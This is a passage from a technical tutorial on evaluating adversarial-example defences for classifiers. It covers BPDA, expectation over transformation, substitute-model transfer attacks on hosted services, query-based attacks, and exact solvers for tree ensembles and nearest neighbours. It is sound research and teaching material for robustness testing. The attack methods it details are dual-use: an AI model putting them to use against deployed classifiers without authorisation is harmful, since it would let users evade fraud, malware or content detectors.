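Line 1 leaves the image (0.5, 0.4) unchanged because both values are already multiples of 0.05. Line 2 runs the linear classifier and gets a score of 0.6 and a loss of 0.44. Line 3 computes the gradient with respect to the quantizer's output, (−0.71, 0.35). Because we treat the quantizer's slope as 1, we also use this as the gradient with respect to the image. Line 4 uses it to move the original image to (0.25, 0.65). Line 5 runs the complete classifier on the new image and gets a score of −0.15, so the predicted class changes.

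The general form works on any layer, including one that doesn't preserve its input. The tester chooses a smooth function that resembles the layer, then uses the real layer in the forward pass and the smooth function's derivative in the backward pass. The stand-in derivatives for spiking networks work the same way.

Thermometer encoding needs this form because it turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. For a pixel value *v* and *l* levels, Athalye and colleagues replace entry *k* of the row with

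$$\min\big(\max(v-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

With ten levels, the stand-in turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every nonzero entry up to 1 recovers the true code, 1111110000. (The paper says to round down, which would turn every entry into zero, so this is probably a slip.) The stand-in has a slope of 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the rest. It only crudely approximates a step function, but it was good enough to break the defence.

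The real layer has to stay in the forward pass because otherwise the attack targets a different classifier. The image (0.28, 0.57) is within the budget of 0.25, and without the quantizer it scores −0.01 and fools the two-pixel classifier. The quantizer turns it into (0.30, 0.55), which scores 0.05 and gets the correct label. An attack that left out the quantizer might stop at (0.28, 0.57) and wrongly report success. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker against thermometer encoding and ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans up each image with a generative model.

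### Averaging over random choices

For a classifier that makes random choices, the attack should raise the average loss over those choices. Athalye and colleagues use expectation over transformation (EOT), which relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If *t* is a random transformation and *f* is the loss, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x)).$$

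The tester runs the classifier *k* times on the same image, with new random choices each time, and averages the *k* gradients before taking the sign.

For example, FGSM has to darken both pixels to fool both classifiers in the defence that picked at random between linear classifiers with weights (3, −1) and (−1, 3). It does so whenever each classifier supplies more than a quarter of the averaged gradients, which happens half the time with two gradients and 89% of the time with ten.

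Noisier gradients require far more samples. For the pixel whose gradient had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, averaging 10 gradients raises the chance of getting the right sign from 54% to 62%. Averaging 100 raises it to 84%, and averaging 1,000 raises it to 99.9%. FGSM with 100 averaged gradients takes about as much computation as 100 steps of PGD with one gradient each, but PGD can correct earlier mistakes.

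Larger budgets can also need more samples. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests of DRIFT, going from 5 to 20 gradients per step lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255 but by about 19 points at 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 alone lowered it by 6.34 points at 8/255, so 20 was probably still too few.

When a defence is both random and non-differentiable, the tester combines EOT with BPDA. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did this against ME-Net, which applies random masks to its input. The attack treated the preprocessing as the identity and averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step. ME-Net's designers had restarted their own attacks many times, but restarts don't make up for ignoring the randomness at each step.

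### Changing variables to avoid an optimization loop

Some defences solve an optimization problem before they classify an image. For example, a defence may search for the closest image that a generative model can produce and classify that instead. Backpropagating through hundreds of search steps can make the gradient vanish or explode.

Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by searching only among images that it wouldn't change. If *g* is the loop, they look for a differentiable function *h* such that

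$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z)\ \text{for every } z,$$

and then attack *z* instead of the pixels. The gradient has to pass through *h* only once.

Suppose a loop in front of the original two-pixel classifier moves every image to the nearest one whose pixels add up to 0.9. The image (0.5, 0.4) already has this sum. All images with this sum have the form *h*(*z*) = (*z*, 0.9 − *z*), so the score is 2*z* − (0.9 − *z*) = 3*z* − 0.9. The attacker lowers *z* from 0.5 to 0.25 and again gets (0.25, 0.65). The loop does not change this image, and the class flips.

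In practice, the loop may not behave as its design suggests. Defense-GAN uses gradient descent to find the closest image that its generator *G* can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched for an adversarial example among the generator's own images by minimizing

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where the term on the right rewards a wrong answer and *c* sets its weight. After 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, the search had succeeded on every image. The average change was about 1.46 times as large as the undefended classifier needed.

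But these examples would fool Defense-GAN only if it always found the closest image. Its search is imperfect and replaces them with other images, which removes the attack's effect. BPDA worked better against the actual defence, but accuracy was still 55%.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues' tests of the nine ICLR 2018 defences show how well these repairs work. The first seven in the table are the ones with obfuscated gradients:

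| Defence | Data | Budget | How the attack worked | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | High-confidence examples that ignore the detector | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (straight-line) | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
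| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (straight-line) | BPDA | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | Iterative attack | 15% |

The straight-line distance budgets are adjusted for the number of pixels. Athalye and colleagues count the first six defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partially broken. The last two defences didn't obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce their robustness below what their designers had claimed.

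Several of the broken defences were originally reported to have much higher accuracy under attack. The PixelDefend paper reported 46%, but left out attacks on the whole system because its gradients were hard to compute. The paper on random resizing and padding reported 32.8% and dismissed an attack that accounted for more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

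Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units, is the case closest to a plain FGSM test because it was originally evaluated with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each step of an iterative attack lowered accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The attack also required fixing an exploding gradient caused by division by numbers close to zero.

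Local intrinsic dimensionality detects adversarial examples by measuring how far an image is from its neighbours. Its designers never intended it as a defence. Optimizing against the detector failed, but the attack succeeded without a repaired gradient because adversarial examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence also got past the detector.

PGD adversarial training, which doesn't obfuscate gradients, kept the 47% accuracy shown in the table. Adding obfuscation to it could even make it less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, which BPDA lowered to 30%. The defenders had trained that network on examples from a weaker attack, so it hadn't learned to resist the stronger one. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone. However, a classifier with usable gradients can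 still have very little robustness, as cascade adversarial training does.

### When a repair makes the attack weaker

BPDA can weaken an attack if it replaces a gradient that was already useful. This happened with SABRE, a defence published at a leading security conference in 2024, which processes images before an adversarially trained network classifies them. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that SABRE's reported accuracy was about 93% at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image grey. SABRE's preprocessing was differentiable, but the evaluation code had wrapped it in BPDA, which gave the attack a worse gradient. With the wrapper removed, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% with 7 attack steps and to 0% with 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget of 8/255.

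SABRE's designers then added a rounding function that was meant to be differentiable. Its output was a rounded value minus a small multiple of the input, so its slope was slightly negative almost everywhere. In the two-pixel classifier, a quantizer with a slope of −0.01 would change the gradient from (−0.71, 0.35) to (0.0071, −0.0035). FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so at a budget of 0.25 it would raise the score from 0.6 to 1.35. This time Carlini had to add BPDA, which raised the attack's success rate to 100% on a CIFAR-10 model he had trained with the published code.

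On MNIST, the same version rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, and the attack succeeded on only 21% of images at a budget of 0.3. Some of that resistance is probably real. If an attacker brightens a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, the defence still rounds it to 0, so the change has no effect and the zero gradient is correct. When Carlini rounded to multiples of 0.1 instead, the success rate rose to 100%.

A third version rounded its inputs to a few levels and appeared to keep 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini removed the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test, where accuracy was 0%. Leaving the real layer out of the forward pass can therefore work, as long as the final test includes it. On a fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing the direction of its steps lowered it to 4%.

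A complicated stand-in can also be worse than a simple one. Sitawarin and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations, on a ten-class part of ImageNet. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, report these accuracies after 40 steps of PGD with averaged gradients at 16/255:

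| Gradient used for the transformations | All transformations | Only differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly small networks trained to imitate them | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.06% |

In their own evaluation, BaRT's designers used networks that imitate its transformations. Each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network can't imitate a crop that moves pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. One bad imitation can also spoil the gradient for a whole series of transformations.

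This is a reason to use exact gradients whenever they exist, even if they take a lot of computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the usual BPDA attack on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise in many steps. The attack saves time and memory by treating the whole cleaning process as the identity, although the process has a gradient. High accuracy under that attack could be due to the approximation rather than the defence. The safest approach is to run the attack with both the exact gradient and the approximation, and to count an image as robust only if both attacks fail.

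An attack that averages exact gradients can still be too weak. Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence from differentiable transformations and tuned it for robustness. Its accuracy was 70.79% against PGD and 85.46% against AutoAttack, both with averaging. An attack with a different loss and an optimizer suited to noisy gradients lowered its accuracy to 6.34%. They attribute the stronger attack's improvement to less variation between gradients.

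A repaired FGSM may still fail on a real network. It succeeds on the two-pixel examples because they are linear, so one correct set of signs is enough. On a real network, a stand-in may get many signs wrong. If the loss were linear, all the gradient entries were equally large and 60% of the signs were right, one step would raise the loss by only 20% as much as a step with every sign right. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, and they used between 100 and 10,000 in their tests. A repaired gradient is therefore better used in PGD than in FGSM, and a failed FGSM step with BPDA is weak evidence of robustness.

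### Defences built to defeat BPDA

Treating a preprocessor as the identity works only if its output resembles its input. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposed randomised defences that deliberately violate this condition. One, FD+RDG, combines feature distillation (FD), a form of JPEG compression, with a random distortion (RDG) that moves pixels and drops more than 20% of them.

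Neither feature distillation nor the random distortion does well alone. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) found that feature distillation was about as vulnerable as an undefended network to a black-box attack adapted to the defence, except in one CIFAR-10 test, where it gained 13.8 points. *FenceBox* (2020) found that the random distortion resisted BPDA, but accuracy fell below 20% once the attack also averaged its gradients.

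No independent group seems to have published a test of FD+RDG, so its robustness remains unknown. Even if the combination slows the search for adversarial examples, Athalye and colleagues argue that extra attack time shouldn't count as robustness, because an attacker who needs ten seconds instead of one can still fool the classifier.

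## Attacking without the classifier's own gradient

When no repair produces a usable gradient, the choice of attack depends on what the tester has access to. A tester who has the complete tree ensemble or nearest-neighbour classifier can often compute the smallest successful change exactly, and so determine whether an image has an adversarial example within the budget. A tester who can only send inputs and read scores should search by trial and error. If the classifier returns only labels, the tester can use a slower search or a transfer attack, which still uses FGSM but builds the examples on a different, smooth model in the hope that the target also misclassifies them.

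### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attack a target without its weights, training data or probabilities. They train their own neural network, the substitute, to imitate the target's labels:

1. Collect a few suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train the substitute on those labels.
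4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel by a small step λ, using the formula below.
5. Add the new images to the set and repeat from step 2, usually for six rounds.
6. Run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the target.

If *F* is the substitute's probability for the label that the target gave, step 4 is

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F(x)\big).$$

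This puts new images where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels give more information about the boundaries between classes. Adding random noise to the images instead didn't work. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images grow to 6,400 after six rounds.

The researchers tested this on MetaMind, an online service that had trained an MNIST network for them with 94.97% accuracy. Starting from 150 test images, they trained a substitute that reached only 81.20% accuracy, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made using the substitute at a budget of 0.3. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was 67.00% and MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the examples.

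An inaccurate substitute can work because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. The two-pixel classifier multiplied by 200 had a computed gradient of zero, but it assigns the same labels as the original. Suppose a substitute trained on those labels learned the weights (1.5, −1.2), although the correct ratio is 2 to −1. At a budget of 0.25, FGSM on the substitute would still turn (0.5, 0.4) into (0.25, 0.65), which the target misclassifies.

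MetaMind's network had an accuracy of 94.97%, so it would have misclassified about 5% of the images without any attack. A tester should therefore count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, and should also send it images with random changes of the same size as the attack's.

The choice of substitute also matters. Across nine substitute architectures, with a budget of 0.4, between 43.48% and 75.74% of the examples fooled a local target. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target. It is safer to try several substitutes, because a tester who had tried only the worst one would have greatly overestimated the target's robustness, although Papernot and colleagues call the effect of architecture limited.

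A failed transfer attack may only mean that the substitute was poor. For example, the original attack on the JPEG defence that Pintor and colleagues re-examined used a substitute that left out the compression step. They also warn that AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't fool the substitute. The changed image might still have fooled the target, so a transfer test should send the target the changed image with the highest loss.

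### Distilled and FGSM-trained targets

Defensive distillation flattens the gradient by making the logits very large, but the labels depend only on which logit is largest, so a substitute trained on those labels can have an ordinary gradient. Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on these networks, but the examples it produced on a substitute fooled them at every temperature.

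They also attacked MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples. These are the attack success rates:

| Training budget | Attack budget | FGSM on the target itself | FGSM on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The often-quoted 71.25% comes from an attack budget more than twice the training budget, so it doesn't show that the defence failed at the budget it was trained for. Comparing the last two columns gives better evidence of masking. On the network trained at 0.15, attacks using the substitute's gradient succeeded about 28 percentage points more often than attacks using the target's own gradient, at both attack budgets.

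On the network trained at 0.3, the substitute attack almost stopped working at that budget. Papernot and colleagues conclude that making a model robust to larger changes prevents the black-box attack. But Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST networks, also trained on FGSM examples at 0.3, misclassified up to 32.1% of adversarial examples made on other networks. The 1.31% result shows that this transfer attack failed, but it doesn't establish whether the network was robust.

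### Transfer between kinds of model

Many classifiers with no useful gradient aren't neural networks. In the companion study, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues measured how often adversarial MNIST examples made using one kind of model also fool another.

They first trained five copies of each kind of model on separate sets of 10,000 images. At least 94% of the examples made on one logistic regression fooled each of the others. For neural networks, the figure was at least 49%. Examples transferred less well between support vector machines, between trees and between nearest-neighbour classifiers.

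To test transfer between different kinds of classifier, they used FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the neural network, the logistic regression and a smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier. The examples made on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. Depending on the source of the examples, the tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of them, and the neural network between 0.82% and 38.27%. The nearest-neighbour classifier was also relatively resistant. The examples made on the tree changed the inputs much less than the others did, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

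Examples from the logistic regression transferred better than those from the neural network, except when the target was a neural network. A linear model is therefore a good first substitute when attacking a tree or a support vector machine, and it needs little computation.

Decision trees are hard to imitate through queries, even though transferred examples fool them easily. After nine rounds with an improved procedure, a neural-network substitute matched 83.79% to 89.28% of the labels from the other four kinds of model, but only 61.10% of the tree's. A logistic regression substitute matched 34.14% of the tree's labels. A tester who has the original training data should try both the query method and a substitute trained on that data.

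The improved procedure periodically reverses the sign of λ. Limiting each later round to 400 new images reduces the total for ten rounds from 102,400 queries to 3,600, but the substitute then matches fewer labels. Even without these changes, 800 queries were enough to train logistic-regression substitutes for models hosted by Amazon and Google. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, which helps explain its high error rate.

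### Searching with scores

If the classifier returns scores, a tester can estimate the gradient without backpropagation by applying the finite-difference test to one input value at a time. This takes two queries per value, so one FGSM step on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, takes 6,144 queries. Ten steps of PGD on the same image take 61,440, and FGSM on all 10,000 test images takes about 61 million.

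Boytsov and colleagues use fewer queries by dividing the pixels into groups and changing the pixels in each group together. Grouping the CIFAR-10 values in fives would cut the number of queries from 6,144 to 1,230, but all five values in a group would get the same sign.

The SPSA attack changes every value at random, so it needs only two queries per estimate, but each value's estimate then includes the effects of the other 3,071. If the loss were linear and all gradient entries had the same size, averaging 300 estimates would give the right sign for about 62% of the values. Using the signs from these 600 queries would raise the loss about a quarter as much as using the exact signs.

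Small changes to the input can also leave the reported score unchanged. If a service rounds probabilities to four decimal places, it reports the correct class's probability as 1.0000 whenever the logit margin is above about 9.9. A larger change may help, as it does with a quantizer.

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating gradients. It picks a random square patch of the image, moves the values in it to the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the classifier's score gets worse. The squares shrink as the search continues. AutoAttack normally allows it 5,000 queries per image, fewer than the coordinate method needs to estimate a single CIFAR-10 gradient.

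Boytsov and colleagues compared these attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their "front end" is the small denoiser that leaves images nearly unchanged but masks the gradient. The finite-difference attack used 10 steps of PGD:

| ResNet-18 classifier | Ordinary PGD | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
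| Random choice of three networks | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end stopped ordinary PGD, and the random choice stopped the query attacks. Each kind of attack still worked against the other defense. A tester who faces both defenses needs the BPDA variant. AutoAttack's setting for randomized classifiers omits Square Attack, so a tester who relies on that setting may miss gradient masking that queries could reveal.

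Query attacks can also be weak on larger images. An ImageNet vision transformer with a front end kept 62% accuracy under finite-difference PGD, but fell to 0% under the BPDA variant.

### Searching with labels alone

Decision-based attacks start from an image that the classifier gets wrong and move it towards the original. Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, takes random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label.

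HopSkipJump, a later attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, takes more carefully chosen steps. It first finds the boundary between the right and wrong labels by repeated halving. For the multiplied two-pixel classifier, the search could start at (0, 0.9), which differs from the original (0.5, 0.4) by 0.5 in each pixel. The label is still wrong when the change is halved to 0.25, right at 0.125 and 0.1875, and wrong again at 0.219. After five queries, including one for the starting image, the attacker has an adversarial example that changes each pixel by 0.219, close to the minimum of 0.2.

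In this example, the starting image happened to lie in the best direction. On a real image, HopSkipJump makes many small random changes at the boundary, records which ones produce the wrong label, and averages them to estimate a better direction. It then takes a step and searches for the boundary again. A common setting uses 100√*t* random changes in round *t*, so 25 rounds take about 8,600 queries, plus those for the halving. Boundary Attack usually needs many more queries because it doesn't estimate a direction for its steps.

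Both attacks look for a small change instead of using a fixed budget. An image counts as broken if the smallest change found is no larger than ε. If that change is larger, more queries might still reduce it.

### Exact answers for trees

An exact solver can prove that a tree ensemble has no adversarial example within the budget. Take the three trees that contributed 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2 to an image's score, and suppose that the image is (0.5, 0.4) and that they work as follows:

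- Tree 1 gives 0.8 if the first pixel is above 0.45, and 0.1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 0.3 if the second pixel is below 0.5, and −0.4 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives −0.2 if the first pixel is above 0.3, and −0.6 otherwise.

These thresholds create six boxes:

| First pixel | Second pixel | Score | Largest change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.45 | Below 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Above 0.45 | 0.5 or more | 0.2 | 0.1 |
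| Above 0.3, up to 0.45 | Below 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.45 | 0.5 or more | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Up to 0.3 | Below 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Up to 0.3 | 0.5 or more | −0.9 | 0.2 |

The smallest change that makes the score negative is 0.1, so the classifier is provably robust on this image at any smaller budget. Listing every box quickly becomes impossible, since one threshold on each of 784 pixels would create 2^784 boxes.

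Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, therefore express the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One variable for each test records whether the changed image passes it, and one for each leaf records whether the image reaches that leaf. The constraints require that:

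- the answers to tests on the same pixel agree, so a pixel below 0.3 must also be below 0.45
- the image reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, in line with the answers to the tests
- the sum of the chosen leaves' values gives the wrong class

The solver then minimizes the largest change to any pixel. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains that if the solver determines that no solution exists, there is no adversarial example.

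Kantchelian and colleagues applied this to classifiers that told 2s from 6s on MNIST, using 100 images that every model classified correctly. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80 trees had error rates of only 0.25% and 0.20%, but smaller changes were enough to fool them than the other models under every measure of distance. The comparison with linear models is reliable because the solver found the smallest possible changes for both. For the neural network, they used PGD, which may have missed smaller changes, so the true gap could be narrower.

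They also trained a more robust boosted ensemble on adversarial examples that changed only a few pixels. The solver had not finished after a day. The best solutions it found in an hour suggested that an attacker had to change more pixels to fool the new ensemble than the original, but the new ensemble was easier to fool under the maximum norm.

Later solvers are faster. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes Veritas, which searches a graph of the trees' leaves. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) cites a combined method that handles ensembles of 800 trees. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted trees were generally easier to verify than random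 forests. If a solver runs out of time, the tester should report the image as undecided.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, shows why an exact check is worth the effort. The study tested models that detect attacks in network traffic. Its budgets apply to standardized, log-transformed features, and at 0.5 an attacker could change a typical feature about fivefold. The table gives the share of malicious traffic that each model still detected at that budget:

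| Attack | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a substitute | 100.0% | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| SimBA, a one-feature-at-a-time query search | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% |
| White-box PGD | – | – | 22.0% |
| Exact solver | 98.8–99.3% | 99.3–99.7% | – |

Transferred FGSM barely affected the trees, and the solver confirmed that they were robust. The ranges allow for undecided cases. The same attack missed most of the adversarial examples on the convolutional network. An exact solver could also show whether the perfect FGSM score for the breast-cancer trees in Eniolade's audit reflected robustness.

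The results for traffic and MNIST don't conflict. Zaro let the attacker change only 42 of 82 features and suspects, but hasn't checked, that many of the trees' tests use the other 40. On MNIST, the attacker could change every pixel. The small number of features in the traffic data also limited the query search to at most about 170 queries per input for two passes.

### Exact answers for nearest neighbours

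For a classifier that copies the label of the single closest stored image, the exact calculation is simpler. The changed image *z* is wrong if some stored image *b* from another class is closer than every correct-class image *a*. The terms in ‖z‖² cancel, so each comparison is linear:

$$\|z-b\|_2^2 \le \|z-a\|_2^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2(a-b)\cdot z \le \|a\|_2^2-\|b\|_2^2 .$$

For each *b*, minimizing the largest pixel change subject to these conditions is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The smallest answer over all the wrong-class images is the exact minimum change.

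MNIST has 60,000 training images, so this could mean about 54,000 linear programs for each test image. A quick bound rules out many of them. To make *b* closer than *a*, the attacker needs a budget of at least

$$\frac{\|x-b\|_2^2-\|x-a\|_2^2}{2\sum_i |a_i-b_i|}.$$

If this bound is larger than the smallest change found so far, the tester can skip *b*. If every wrong-class image has some *a* for which the bound exceeds ε, the classifier is robust on the image being tested, and the tester doesn't need to solve any linear programs. Majority votes among several neighbours are harder to check because many groups of neighbours can produce the wrong label.

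### Whether masking still protects

A defender may argue that masking makes adversarial examples harder to find, even though it doesn't remove them. This argument is strongest for a service that keeps its weights secret, returns only labels, limits queries and picks a network at random for each query. An attacker can't use BPDA without the weights, and the random choice makes trial and error unreliable. In Boytsov and colleagues' tests, choosing randomly among three networks raised accuracy under Square Attack from 1% to 76%.

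Query limits don't fully prevent transfer attacks, because the attacker can reuse the substitute. Against Amazon's model, a substitute trained with 800 queries was enough to make adversarial examples from 10,000 images. Papernot and colleagues say the queries are also hard to detect if they are split among several users. Keeping the weights secret may also do little to prevent attacks if the service reveals scores. Without access to the weights, SimBA reduced detection by Zaro's convolutional network to 18.7%, about as low as white-box PGD did.

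In the strongest transfer result against a randomized defence, Boytsov and colleagues broke their random mixture with examples made on its classifiers without the front ends. This required those classifiers' weights, which an attacker could realistically have when a company puts a private front end on a public network. The result doesn't show what would happen if all the weights were secret and the attacker had to train a substitute through a limited number of noisy queries.

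But even in that best case, the protection doesn't come from masking the gradient. An attacker without the weights can't compute the gradient anyway, and one with the weights can often repair or bypass the masked gradient. Adding the masking front ends to the three randomly chosen networks changed accuracy from 76% to 74% under Square Attack and from 66% to 64% under finite-difference PGD. The random choice made the classifier resist queries, and a defender could combine it with secret weights and query limits without masking anything. Anyone who claims that a defence makes attacks harder should report what access the attacker has and how many queries the best known attack needs, separately from robust accuracy.
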